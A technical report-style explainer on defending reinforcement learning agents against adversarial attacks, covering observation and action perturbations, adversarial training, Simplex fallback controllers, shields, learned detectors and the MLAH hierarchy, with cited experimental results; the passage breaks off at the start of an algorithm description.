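# Defending reinforcement learning agents with auxiliary policies when the attacker is unknown

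## The agent, the attacks and what the defender may not know

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Engineers have used it to train game players, robots, driving software and controllers for energy systems. An agent that does well in training can still fail when someone later interferes with it, and a slight error in a sensor reading is sometimes enough. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) dates the first demonstrations to 2017, when Sandy Huang and colleagues used small changes to the input to defeat agents that played Atari games.

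Many defences change how the agent trains. Others keep the trained agent and add auxiliary policies that can take over from it, take turns with it or outvote it. How well either approach works depends a good deal on what the defender knew about the attacker beforehand.

### One agent and one task

Cart-pole, a standard teaching task, has all the basic parts of a reinforcement learning problem. A cart runs along a track with a pole hinged on top, and the agent must keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. The *state* at step $t$, written $s_t$, consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent receives an *observation*, which in this task normally equals the state. It then picks an *action* $a_t$, left or right, and receives a *reward* of 1 for every step the pole stays up. The episode ends when the pole tips too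 far, the cart runs off the track, or 500 steps have passed.

A *policy*, $\pi$, is the rule that turns observations into actions, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network supplies the rule. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^{2}r_2+\cdots\big]$$

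Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the episodes that the policy produces, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of one received now. Researchers usually drop the discount when they score a trained cart-pole agent, so the return is the number of steps the episode lasts, at most 500.

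Two more quantities recur in the defences. The *value function* $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The *action value* $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. Their difference is the *advantage*, $A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$. If the pole leans right, a push to the left makes the lean worse, so its advantage is negative. Q-learning agents estimate $Q$ and take the action with the highest estimate.

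### False observations

An *observation attack* changes what the agent sees and leaves the true state alone. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formulation. At each step the attacker $\nu$ replaces the state with a false reading $\tilde{s}_t=\nu(s_t)$, within a limit $\epsilon$, the *attack budget*:

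$$\tilde{s}_t\in\mathcal{B}_{\epsilon}(s_t)=\{x\in\mathcal{S}:\|x-s_t\|_{\infty}\le\epsilon\}$$

The norm measures the largest change in any single number, so each of cart-pole's four readings may move by up to $\epsilon$. The agent draws its action from $\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde{s}_t)$. What happens next depends only on that action and on where the cart and pole really are, and the false reading has no effect of its own. The worst attacker for a given policy is the one that minimises its expected return:

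$$\nu^{*}(\pi)=\arg\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^{2}r_2+\cdots\big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s_t))$$

With $\pi$ fixed, choosing the false readings is itself a reinforcement learning problem. The attacker's action is the false reading, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Anyone who can run the agent often enough can therefore train an attacker for it. An attacker who can read the network's weights can use methods that need less computation. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey by Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), describes the fast gradient sign method as the simplest of these. It takes one step along the gradient of a loss that measures the damage.

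Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, measured the harm on cart-pole. They trained five agents that differed only in their random seed, and all five scored the full 500 without interference. They then set $\epsilon$ to 0.05, which is about three degrees for the pole's angle. The average score fell to 291 under random noise and to 300 under an attacker that tried 32 false readings at each step and kept the one that led to the worst action. One agent still scored 500 under both, while another dropped to 62 under the search. Since random noise did as much harm as the search, the result reflects the agents' brittleness more than the attacker's skill.

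### Other points of attack

An attacker can also change the action after the agent chooses it. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, study agents that choose $a_t$ while the motors carry out $a_t+\delta_t$, with no component of $\delta_t$ larger than $\epsilon$. Or the attacker may change the physical state, by shoving the cart or putting an obstacle in a robot's path. The observations are then accurate, but the agent ends up in states it rarely or never encountered in training.

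In games and traffic, the attacker may be another participant that leaves the agent's sensors and motors alone but behaves in ways that make this particular agent fail. Such an *adversarial policy* is trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the victim's losses as the reward. Every observation is true and every move is legal, so there is no perturbation whose size could be limited. The attacker can also be neutral rather than a rival. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents such attacks and reports that noise-based defences and existing detection methods help only against attacks that manipulate the environment.

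Research on radio jamming uses different terms for a similar problem. The agent is a transmitter that chooses a frequency or a power level, and the jammer floods frequencies with noise so that messages don't arrive. The jammer's budget is its power, or the number of channels it can cover at once. The jammer may also listen to past transmissions and predict the next one.

An attack on training data happens before deployment. Nie and colleagues cite a method by Guanlin Liu and Lifeng Lai that tampers with actions during training until the agent adopts a policy the attacker chose. A backdoor is narrower, because the agent behaves normally until a trigger appears. Poisoned data is a problem for any defence that relies on several policies, because policies trained on the same corrupted experience may share the same fault.

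### Four kinds of knowledge

Research on robust agents often refers to "unknown" attacks, but how much the defender doesn't know varies widely. The defender may or may not know which channel the attacker uses, how large its budget is, how it chooses its interference, and whether it learns from the defence.

A great deal can rest on the channel. The defence that Venkatesh and colleagues examine keeps a set $M_t$ of all the states that could have produced the readings so far, and picks the action whose worst value over that set is best:

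$$\pi(\tilde{s}_t)=\arg\max_{a}\;\min_{m\in M_t\cap\mathcal{B}_{\epsilon}(\tilde{s}_t)}Q(m,a)$$

In their cart-pole version, the set is guaranteed to contain the true state as long as the attacker alters only observations and stays within $\epsilon$, and the cart obeys its known equations of motion. The guarantee no longer holds if someone pushes the cart by hand.

Not knowing the attacker's budget can itself weaken a defence. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) took a trained agent for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and trained it further against gradient attacks, using one fixed strength in each run. Each resulting agent coped with the strength it had trained on, but its protection carried over poorly to much weaker or much stronger attacks, even though the channel and method stayed the same.

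Even within one type of attack, the attacker's training settings matter. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained 432 attackers of one type against each of six defended agents, varying only the attackers' training settings. The settings of the strongest 5 per cent of attackers against one defence overlapped little with those that worked best against another. A defence can therefore look strong because nobody found the settings that work against it. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that most existing defences target specific types of attack, and warns that training on known samples may stop working as attack patterns change.

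Whether the attacker learns, and from what information, can matter as much as the other unknowns. Venkatesh and colleagues also tested the cautious rule on a small grid, where the agent loses a point per step, gains 10 for reaching gold and loses 10 for hitting a bomb. The average return was −159 against attackers that had trained on the rule but saw only the agent's true position, and −435 when the attackers could also see the set of states under consideration.

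A *static attacker* keeps its method fixed once the defence is in use. For example, a network trained to attack the undefended agent and then frozen is static, however long its training took. A *switching attacker* starts and stops its attack, or alternates between methods, without learning from the defence. An *adaptive attacker* designs or retrains its attack against the complete defence, including the rule for choosing among policies. For example, an opponent may be retrained to beat a protected game-playing agent.

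Defences divide along similar lines. An *attack-aware* defence uses examples of the attack or assumptions about how the attacker works. An *attack-agnostic* defence uses neither, though it may still assume a channel or a budget. The cautious rule, for example, requires $\epsilon$ but no examples of attacks. Attacks that were unknown during training can later become known. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) studies agents that guard computer networks against intruders who acquire actions absent from the agents' training. The method trains simulated intruders on the new actions, then adapts the guard to those intruders. This raised the guard's reward and kept its robustness against the original intruders. The method is still attack-aware because someone has to list the new actions first.

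### A primary policy, auxiliary policies and a selector

Defences that add policies have a common layout. The *primary policy* $\pi_0$ does the task. One or more *auxiliary policies* $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$ stand beside it, and together they form the *policy set*. A *selector* $\sigma$ takes in some information $I_t$ and determines which policy acts:

$$k_t=\sigma(I_t),\qquad a_t\sim\pi_{k_t}(\cdot\mid\tilde{s}_t)$$

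A *fallback policy* is an auxiliary policy that takes control only after a warning. The warning usually comes from a *detector*, a model that estimates whether the current state or observation is attacked or unsafe. Safety shields are similar. They block a dangerous action and substitute a safe one, and some hand control to an auxiliary policy. Other selectors compare actual rewards with expected ones, learn from experience during deployment, or pick a policy at random. A voting scheme combines the policies' choices instead of selecting one policy.

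What an attacker can do depends largely on what $I_t$ contains. If the selector uses the current observation, one false observation may mislead both the policy and the selector. An observation attack leaves the rewards correct, because the environment computes them from the true state. But the rewards arrive after the harm has begun, and many deployed systems have no reward signal. A selector that chooses at random uses no information, so the attacker has nothing to falsify, but the selector cannot respond to the attack. Whichever selector is used, the set must contain a policy that performs well under the attack, because choosing among policies does not help if the same false observation misleads all of them.

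### One policy trained for the worst case

The main alternative keeps a single policy and trains it against simulated attacks. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) counts adversarial training among the most widely studied defences against false observations. The aim is the best return under the worst permitted attacker:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu:\,\nu(s)\in\mathcal{B}_{\epsilon}(s)}J(\pi\circ\nu)$$

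where $\pi\circ\nu$ is the policy acting on the readings that $\nu$ supplies. In the direct version, the developer freezes the agent and trains an attacker against it, then updates the agent on attacked episodes, and repeats. A cheaper version trains no attacker. It adds a penalty to the training loss that grows when a small change in the observation would change the agent's choice.

Training an agent against an attacker usually lowers its performance when nobody attacks, and the drop can be large. Nie and colleagues compared ordinary agents with agents trained beside an action attacker. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the return without attack was 5,548 for the ordinary agents and 705 for those trained with the attacker. On HalfCheetah it dropped from 9,745 to 1,461, but on Hopper, a one-legged robot, only from 3,155 to 2,865. The agents trained with the attacker also did worse on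 Ant under the strongest attack, scoring 56 compared with 719 for the ordinary agents.

One likely reason is that a strong attacker can leave the agent with no success to learn from. In their paper on reward-preserving attacks, Schott and colleagues give the example of an agent crossing a narrow bridge. If the attacker completely corrupts its observations during the crossing, the agent can't learn to cross, however long it trains. They therefore adjust the attack in each state so that the agent can still achieve a set fraction of the gap between worst-case and clean return. With that fraction at 0.6, the HalfCheetah agent performed better under attack than agents trained against attacks of fixed or random strength, and it kept more of its clean performance. The experiments used gradient attacks on observations, with three training runs per setting.

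Nie and colleagues train their agent without a simulated attacker. Alongside the ordinary value estimate, the agent learns a second one, which predicts its return if the worst permitted disturbance occurred at every later step. Training balances the two estimates. On Ant, the agent scored 6,228 without an attack and 2,853 under the strongest attack, both higher than the scores from ordinary training.

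Another theoretical question is whether a robust agent must perform worse when it is not under attack. Earlier work had pointed out that a policy that is optimal against the strongest attacker in every state may not exist. Li and colleagues prove that such a policy does exist, and is the same as the ordinary optimal policy, if no false reading within the attacker's budget corresponds to a state with a different best action. In their account, agents fail because the usual training keeps the average error of their value estimates small, while an attacker looks for the largest error.

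The proviso matters because the best push in cart-pole changes direction near the upright position, so a small false reading there can make the agent push the wrong way. Li and colleagues argue that such states are a negligible share of complex tasks. In cart-pole, however, a good agent spends much of its time near them, although a single wrong push there does little harm.

Tests of the approach have become much harsher. In both of their 2026 papers, Andam and colleagues tested each defended agent against 2,328 trained attackers on each of three simulated locomotion tasks. They estimate that earlier evaluations used between 30 and 216 attackers. In the paper on constrained training, a HalfCheetah agent scored 4,983 without attack and 4,802 against its most damaging type of attacker. The best agent's score fell from 5,585 to 4,644 on Walker2d, a two-legged walker, and from 2,617 to 1,487 on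 Hopper, which remains hard.

These results are good, but the test conditions are narrow. The tests fix the attack channel and budget in advance, and Andam and colleagues chose which trained agents to report by their performance under attack, which inflates the figures. Their main comparisons also include no undefended agent, so they don't show how much the defense lowers return when there is no attack.

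On cart-pole, training under attack did not help by itself. Venkatesh and colleagues trained agents on experience gathered under attack, then let them choose the action with the highest estimated value. These agents averaged 418 with no attacker and 134 under the 32-candidate search, worse than the ordinary agents in both cases. Adding the cautious worst-case rule to the ordinary agents, without changing their weights, kept the score at 500 with no attack, under random noise and under the search.

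The rule took about 34 times as much computation per decision. On the small grid, it was so cautious that it averaged −687 without an attack, while an ordinary agent scored 7. It was also vulnerable to an attacker that trained against it. In a fine-tuned version on cart-pole, one of the five protected agents fell to 100 against such an attacker, while its unprotected counterpart scored 335.

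## A detector that hands control to a fallback policy

The simplest way to use an auxiliary policy is as a fallback that takes control when a detector raises an alarm. Control engineers built systems like this long before deep reinforcement learning, and they aimed to prove that the fallback would keep the system safe. A learned detector and fallback can protect machines that nobody can model exactly, but without a proof of safety.

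### The Simplex architecture

The engineering version is the Simplex architecture. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) gave an early account of it, and *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose a team can prove that a slow program always sorts correctly, but can't prove the same of a faster one. The team runs the fast program first and lets it rearrange the list, but not add, delete or change any item. A short check then tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, however many bugs the fast program has.

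Commands to a machine are harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a single command is right. Simplex checks whether the command would leave the machine in a state that the simple controller can handle, which is easier to determine. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the main flight software is complex, while the secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The main software should keep the aircraft within the range where the secondary controller could take over and hold it stable.

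Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, apply the design to neural controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Let $f(s,a)$ be the state that follows when the system takes action $a$ in state $s$, let $\beta(s)$ be the backup controller's action, and let $\mathcal{U}$ be the set of unsafe states. The *recoverable region* $\mathcal{R}$ is the largest set of states for which

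$$s\in\mathcal{R}\;\Rightarrow\;f(s,\beta(s))\in\mathcal{R},\qquad \mathcal{R}\cap\mathcal{U}=\varnothing$$

If the backup takes over while the system is in $\mathcal{R}$, the system stays in $\mathcal{R}$ at every later step and never becomes unsafe. A decision module checks each command from the neural controller before it takes effect. If the command would take the system outside $\mathcal{R}$, the backup acts instead.

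Phan and colleagues give the example of a rover whose backup brakes as hard as it can. From speed $v$, with maximum deceleration $a_{\max}$, the rover needs $v^2/(2a_{\max})$ to stop. If $a_{\max}$ is 2 metres per second squared, it stops within 1 metre from a speed of 2 metres per second and within 4 metres from a speed of 4 metres per second. A rover 3 metres from a wall is therefore recoverable at the lower speed, but at the higher speed the backup can no longer prevent a crash.

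The guarantee holds whatever the primary policy does, so it covers a poisoned policy as well as an unreliable one. But the defender has to know a lot about the system. The defender needs a proof that the backup works throughout $\mathcal{R}$, and the decision module needs a model of the dynamics that is accurate at least one step ahead. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, in *RSimplex*, warn that a physical failure can change those dynamics so that the original design no longer fits the machine. The module also needs the true state. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have it, and *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), on AI agents in electricity grids, points out that Simplex and safety shields both rest on this assumption.

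The guarantee also covers only safety. A rover that brakes and stays put is safe but never reaches its destination, and in the traditional design the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. Phan and colleagues therefore return control to the neural controller, for instance when a simulation shows that it would not trigger another handover within a set number of steps. While the backup drives, they retrain the neural controller on the actions it would have taken, penalizing every unrecoverable one.

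On an inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues also tried replacing each unrecoverable action with the backup's action and training on the replacement. Controllers trained this way produced an unrecoverable action from every one of 1,000 random starting states, while controllers trained with the penalty produced none. A policy may never learn to act safely on its own if a backup corrects its actions during training.

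Later work has relaxed some of these demands. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) relies on checks while the system runs, so the backup need not be verified in advance. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) switches between a learned policy and a fallback that it assumes can reach the goal, though not necessarily efficiently. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still builds on Simplex to protect learned controllers during operation, because realistic systems cannot yet be completely verified.

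A poor backup can also make the whole system overly conservative. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) finds this problem in all three methods it compares, which assess the primary policy by whether the backup manoeuvre would still work. If the rover's primary policy could steer around an obstacle but its backup can only brake, the decision module will block a safe turn.

### Shields

A shield works on single actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from a formal safety rule and a rough model of the environment. Their example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. Once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds.

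Alshiekh and colleagues build the shield by treating the problem as a game in which the environment makes the worst moves the model allows. The shield permits only actions after which it can still win. It forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow could add 6 litres with nothing flowing out. A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses or replace an unsafe action afterwards. The second method works with a policy that is already trained, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

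Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the rule and forbids an action only if, under the model, that action could lead to a violation. The proof applies only if the environment behaves in a way the model allows. If an attacker raised the inflow to 3 litres per second, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow. A false reading from the level gauge would have the same effect.

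### Learning the detector and the fallback from attacks

For a walking robot with dozens of joint angles and velocities, a verified backup policy and a usable model of its dynamics are both hard to obtain. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) require neither in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*. They treat the primary policy and the dynamics as black boxes, search in simulation for successful attacks, and use the results to train a detector and a fallback policy.

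The attacks change the robot's physical state, not its observations. The attacker acts only once in an episode, shifting the state by up to $\epsilon$ in any of the chosen dimensions, much as a bump in the ground or turbulence might.

**The safety reward.** Xiong and colleagues first turn the safety rule into a number that is positive when the state is safe. Their rule for Hopper, the one-legged robot, requires the height $z$ to stay above 0.8 and the pitch $p$ below 1. A state must meet both conditions, so the lower margin counts:

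$$L(s)=\min(z-0.8,\;1-p)$$

A Hopper at height 1.1 with a pitch of 0.4 scores 0.3. An episode's score is the lowest score among its states, so a single fall makes it negative.

**The search.** For each state $s_k$ along a safe episode, the search looks for a shifted state $s'$ within $\epsilon$ that makes the rest of the episode as unsafe as possible:

$$\min_{s'\in P_\epsilon(s_k)}\;\min_{s\in\tau(s')}L(s)$$

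Here $P_\epsilon(s_k)$ is the set of permitted shifts and $\tau(s')$ is the path that the primary policy follows from $s'$. Scoring each shift takes one simulation, so Xiong and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, a method for minimising a function with few evaluations. It scores 10 random shifts and fits a statistical model to the results. It then tries 30 more, each chosen for the greatest expected improvement under the model. That makes 40 simulations per state, or 40,000 for an episode of 1,000 steps. For the Humanoid robot, they narrowed the search to the nine features that mattered most.

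The detector, usually a small neural network, learns to classify states as safe or unsafe. Every state in an episode that stays safe is labeled safe. If an episode ends in a violation, every state after the shift is labeled unsafe, even those where the robot is still upright. The detector therefore learns to predict where this particular primary policy will fail. In Simplex, the alarm instead depends on whether the backup policy can still keep the robot safe, which these labels don't record.

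**The fallback's reward.** The fallback policy trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, on a reward with two parts:

$$R_{\text{aux}}(s)=\mathbb{1}[D(s)=\text{safe}]+L(s)$$

The first term is 1 if the detector $D$ labels the state safe and 0 otherwise, so the fallback learns to return the robot to states the primary policy can handle. The second term is the safety reward, and the fallback gets no reward for moving forward.

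**The switching rule.** At every step the fallback acts if the detector labels the current state unsafe, and the primary policy acts if not:

$$a_t=\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{aux}}(s_t)&\text{if }D(s_t)=\text{unsafe}\\ \pi_0(s_t)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The rule has no memory, so the primary policy regains control as soon as the detector is satisfied.

### Old attacks and new ones

Xiong and colleagues tested the scheme on 20 controllers. Fifteen drove simulated robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid), and the others controlled a pendulum, two platoons of cars, a helicopter and an F-16 fighter. For the robots, they started $\epsilon$ at 0.001 and raised it until random shifts could make every available controller fail. The final values ranged from 0.001 to 0.02. On the undefended controllers, the search caused a violation in 0.26 to 14.83 per cent of trials, more often than random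 shifts did in every case.

They then measured the defence in two ways. In a *replay test*, they attacked the original policy and then tried the successful attacks on the shielded system, which survived between 82.6 and 100 per cent of them. In a *fresh search*, they ran the Bayesian optimisation again on the shielded system, and it found between 22.9 and 100 per cent fewer unsafe states than on the original. Each controller's name in the table ends with the algorithm that trained it.

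| Controller | Replay test: attacks prevented | Fresh search: reduction in unsafe states |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid-ppo | 91.9% | 22.9% |
| Hopper-ppo | 97.8% | 28.0% |
| HalfCheetah-a2c | 91.4% | 34.5% |
| Ant-a2c | 82.6% | 66.2% |
| Ant-sac | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| F16-ppo | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Pendulum-ddpg | 100% | 100% |

Averaged over all 20 controllers, the replay test gives 95 per cent and the fresh search 69 per cent. For the 15 robots alone, the figures are 93 and 59 per cent.

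The gap arises because the two tests start from different states. The replay test uses states where the original policy failed, the kind the detector and the fallback trained on. The fresh search looks for any state where the shielded system fails, including states the detector wrongly passes as safe and states where the fallback itself makes the robot fall. Suppose the original search finds 100 unsafe states for Hopper-ppo. The shield saves the robot in about 98 of them, but an equally long search of the shielded system still finds about 72 unsafe states, most of which must be new.

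The fresh search is therefore the better guide to a new attack, because an attacker who can run the shielded system, or a copy of it, has no reason to stick to the old list. In this report's terms, the fresh search is a weak adaptive attacker because it tries 40 shifts per state and may shift the robot only once. It still cut the measured protection by more than two-thirds on Hopper-ppo and Humanoid. The protection held up well on the F-16, the pendulum and most of the Ant controllers.

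The scheme is attack-aware because the detector learns from examples of successful attacks. Those examples depend on the channel, $\epsilon$, the features searched, the search method and the primary policy. Xiong and colleagues checked whether the states that defeat one controller also defeat others for the same robot. On Hopper, 98 per cent of the states that defeated the ppo controller also defeated the a2c controller, but only 13 per cent of those that defeated the a2c controller also defeated the ppo controller. A team that replaces or retrains its primary policy would probably have to repeat the search and train a new detector.

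### Why there is no guarantee

Xiong and colleagues give two reasons why they can't guarantee safety. First, some states may be unrecoverable. For example, a robot may already have so much forward momentum that it will fall whatever any policy does. Second, the detector and the fallback train only on attacks that the search found, so the states they encounter in use may differ from those in training. Xiong and colleagues add that even with a perfect detector, a fallback trained by reinforcement learning may not be reliable.

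Unrecoverable states probably explain little of the poor result on Hopper-ppo. The shielded system survived 97.8 per cent of the original attacks, so nearly all the states in those attacks were recoverable. A new search could still concentrate on the few that were not, but missed detections and a fallback that fails outside its training data seem more likely causes.

No fallback policy can rescue a system from an unrecoverable state, so the timing of the handover is critical. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, says that designers often confuse safe states with recoverable ones. If a monitor waits until the system reaches the edge of the safe set, it may hand over a system that can no longer be recovered, like the rover travelling at 4 metres per second 3 metres from the wall. The alarm therefore has to come early, when the evidence of an attack is weaker, so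 it is more often wrong.

### The cost of false alarms

A detector makes a decision at every step, so a small error rate adds up. Suppose it raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of normal steps. An episode of 1,000 steps then has about ten false alarms on average, each causing a needless handover. If the errors are independent, the chance of an episode without a false alarm is about 1 in 23,000. If the fallback keeps control for 20 steps each time, it controls nearly a fifth of the episode.

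Real attacks are usually rare, which makes the ratio worse. If an attacker strikes in one episode out of 100, the operator sees about 1,000 needless handovers for each real attack. To limit false alarms to one episode in ten, the detector would need an error rate of about 0.01 per cent per step. In practice, neighbouring states look alike and errors tend to come in runs, so ten false alarms may amount to a single handover lasting ten steps.

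Current detectors can have false-alarm rates far above 1 per cent. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) is a detector for backdoored agents that learns only from clean behaviour, so it needs no examples of the attack. It models how the agent normally acts and flags steps where the model's uncertainty is unusually high. Against a recent backdoor attack on the Atari games Pong and Breakout, it caught 75 and 80 per cent of the affected steps, with false alarms on about 10 per cent of the clean ones. At that rate, 200 clean steps, the length of the longest episode in the paper's setup, would produce about 20 false alarms. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more of the attack. PolicyGuard only detects attacks, so its tests don't measure how much the alarms would hurt the agent's performance if each one triggered a handover.

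The harm done by a needless handover depends on the fallback policy. With the detector at its normal setting, Xiong and colleagues found an average difference of only 5.78 per cent between the returns of the shielded and original policies, over 1,000 simulations per controller with small random shifts at the start. When they varied the detector's threshold, more interventions on Ant prevented more attacks but sharply reduced the return. On Hopper, Humanoid, the pendulum and the car platoons, too many interventions made the system less safe.

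This happens because the fallback learned to bring the robot back to states where the primary policy can take over, and it may be unable to keep the robot upright by itself for long. A defender can't just make the detector more sensitive and accept a lower return, because past a certain point false alarms cause the failures that the defence should prevent. The F-16 and the helicopter were exceptions, and more interventions made them safer without reducing performance.

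Other designs discourage needless handovers during training. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) describes agents that defend computer networks and fall back to an action called "sleep" when confidence in the chosen action is low, the budget for its side effects is exhausted, or the estimate of its risk is uncertain. Training penalises every override of the chosen action. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that evaluations report false alarms, delays and successful recoveries alongside task success, because a system that keeps stopping unnecessarily hasn't solved the problem.

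### When the attacker reaches the sensors

In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, the detector always saw the robot's true state. Most research on runtime safety makes a similar assumption, according to *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025). Some schemes from 2025 and 2026 do not make this assumption.

*TRACER* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) protects an adaptive cruise controller, which keeps a car at a suitable distance from the one in front. Its detector takes the observed gap, speed and relative speed, and uses a standard car-following model to calculate how strongly the car's acceleration should respond to a small change in each. Yang and colleagues record the smallest and largest values of these three sensitivities in simulated driving without attacks. If any sensitivity later leaves its range, a learned recovery policy takes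 over. It estimates the true state from the last eight observations and chooses the next speed.

They tested six kinds of attack, most of which corrupt what the controller receives, in a simulation of six vehicles on a ring road. Recovery started in all 60 attacked episodes. It started in less than 0.1 seconds for five of the attacks, and after 8.7 seconds on average for the sixth, which freezes the speed reading at its value when the attack begins. In steady traffic the frozen reading is almost right at first, and the error in the gap builds up slowly. On average, the car drove on false data for more than a quarter of the 30-second attack. Once the recovery policy was in control, the average error in the gap stayed between 0.21 and 0.41 metres, depending on the attack.

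TRACER comes close to being attack-agnostic. Its detector uses only clean driving data, and its recovery policy trains on clean driving with random noise. However, Yang and colleagues compared noise levels on the same six attacks before choosing one, so the attacks did influence the design. All six attacks were static, and they leave unseen attacks to future work. They also don't report a false alarm rate. The detector's limits are the minimum and maximum of the calibration data, so that data triggers no false alarms, but ordinary driving in other traffic could well fall outside them.

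Al-Eryani asks under what conditions a monitor can work if an attacker controls some of its inputs. In the mobile phone network considered, a learned policy balances the load between cells, and the monitor depends partly on reports from handsets. An attacker who falsifies these reports is more dangerous than one who creates real congestion. Real congestion poses no special problem, because the monitor receives accurate load data and can hand control to the fallback policy in time.

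If three thermometers in one room read 20, 20 and 90 degrees, and at most one is false, the room is at 20. With only two, reading 20 and 90, nobody can tell which is right. In general, if the attacker controls $q$ channels, the monitor must be able to determine whether the system is safe after losing any $2q$ of them. Al-Eryani proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a monitor that waits until the system has left its normal range, provided that the measurements are free of noise and the switch is immediate. Where the condition fails, a safe and an unsafe course of events can produce the same readings, so a better detector or more training data can't distinguish them.

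A cautious monitor can still keep the system safe in that case. Like the cautious cart-pole rule, it checks every state that could have produced the readings and hands over if any of them is too close to the limit. In a simulation with a safety limit of 1, a monitor that trusted the attacker's readings never handed over, and the load deviation reached 52.9. The cautious monitor handed over at step 13, and the deviation peaked at 0.58. The system stays safe, but an attacker who can push it towards the limit can force a handover at will and so control when the primary policy runs.

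Trusted sensors let the monitor tolerate more corrupt channels. In one of Al-Eryani's configurations, three counters that handsets could not falsify raised the limit from two to six. It also matters which channels are trusted. Spreading them out was not always best, since two neighbouring counters gave more protection than two placed as far apart as possible.

*Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a small simulated vehicle with five sensors, two of which are under attack, though the designers don't know which two. The filter estimates the state from every group of three sensors. As long as no more than two sensors are attacked, at least one group contains only unattacked sensors. The vehicle left its safe area without the filter but stayed inside with it, and the filter intervened only near the boundary.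 *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) extends the method to drones and allows for limited noise in the unattacked sensors.

These results need no examples of the attack and no limit on how wrong a false reading can be. They do need a model of the dynamics and a limit on how many sensors the attacker controls. The attacks on Atari games and simulated robots usually make a small change to every reading at once. This corrupts every sensor, so counting the corrupted ones doesn't help.

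## Switching policies when rewards fall short of expectation

An attacker who falsifies observations can also mislead a detector that relies on them, but rewards offer separate evidence. If an agent's rewards suddenly fall below what it has learned to expect, something has changed, whatever the cause. *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries* (Havens, Jiang and Sarkar, 2018) bases a defence on this idea, called the Meta-Learned Advantage Hierarchy (MLAH).

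MLAH has two policies for the task and a *master policy* that chooses between them. The *nominal sub-policy* is the primary policy and handles normal conditions. The *adversarial sub-policy* is an auxiliary policy for periods when someone is falsifying the observations. It is part of the defence, unlike the hostile opponents that are also called adversarial policies. All three policies, including the primary one, keep training while the agent is in use.

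### How the hierarchy learns

The master's evidence is the advantage, estimated from what happens at each step. The agent compares the value it expected with the reward it received plus the value of where it seems to have ended up:

$$\zeta_t=r_t+\gamma V(\tilde{s}_{t+1})-V(\tilde{s}_t)$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the agent values its current position at 50. If it receives a reward of 1 and values the next position at 49.5, $\zeta_t$ is almost exactly zero, so things are going as expected. If it values the next position at only 30, $\zeta_t$ is −19.3. The advantage estimate is a weighted sum of these differences over a recent window of steps. Each sub-policy has its own value estimates, so the same window yields two numbers, and the master receives only this pair:

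$$\mathbf{A}_t=\big[A^{\text{nom}}_t,\;A^{\text{adv}}_t\big]$$

The algorithm then runs as follows.

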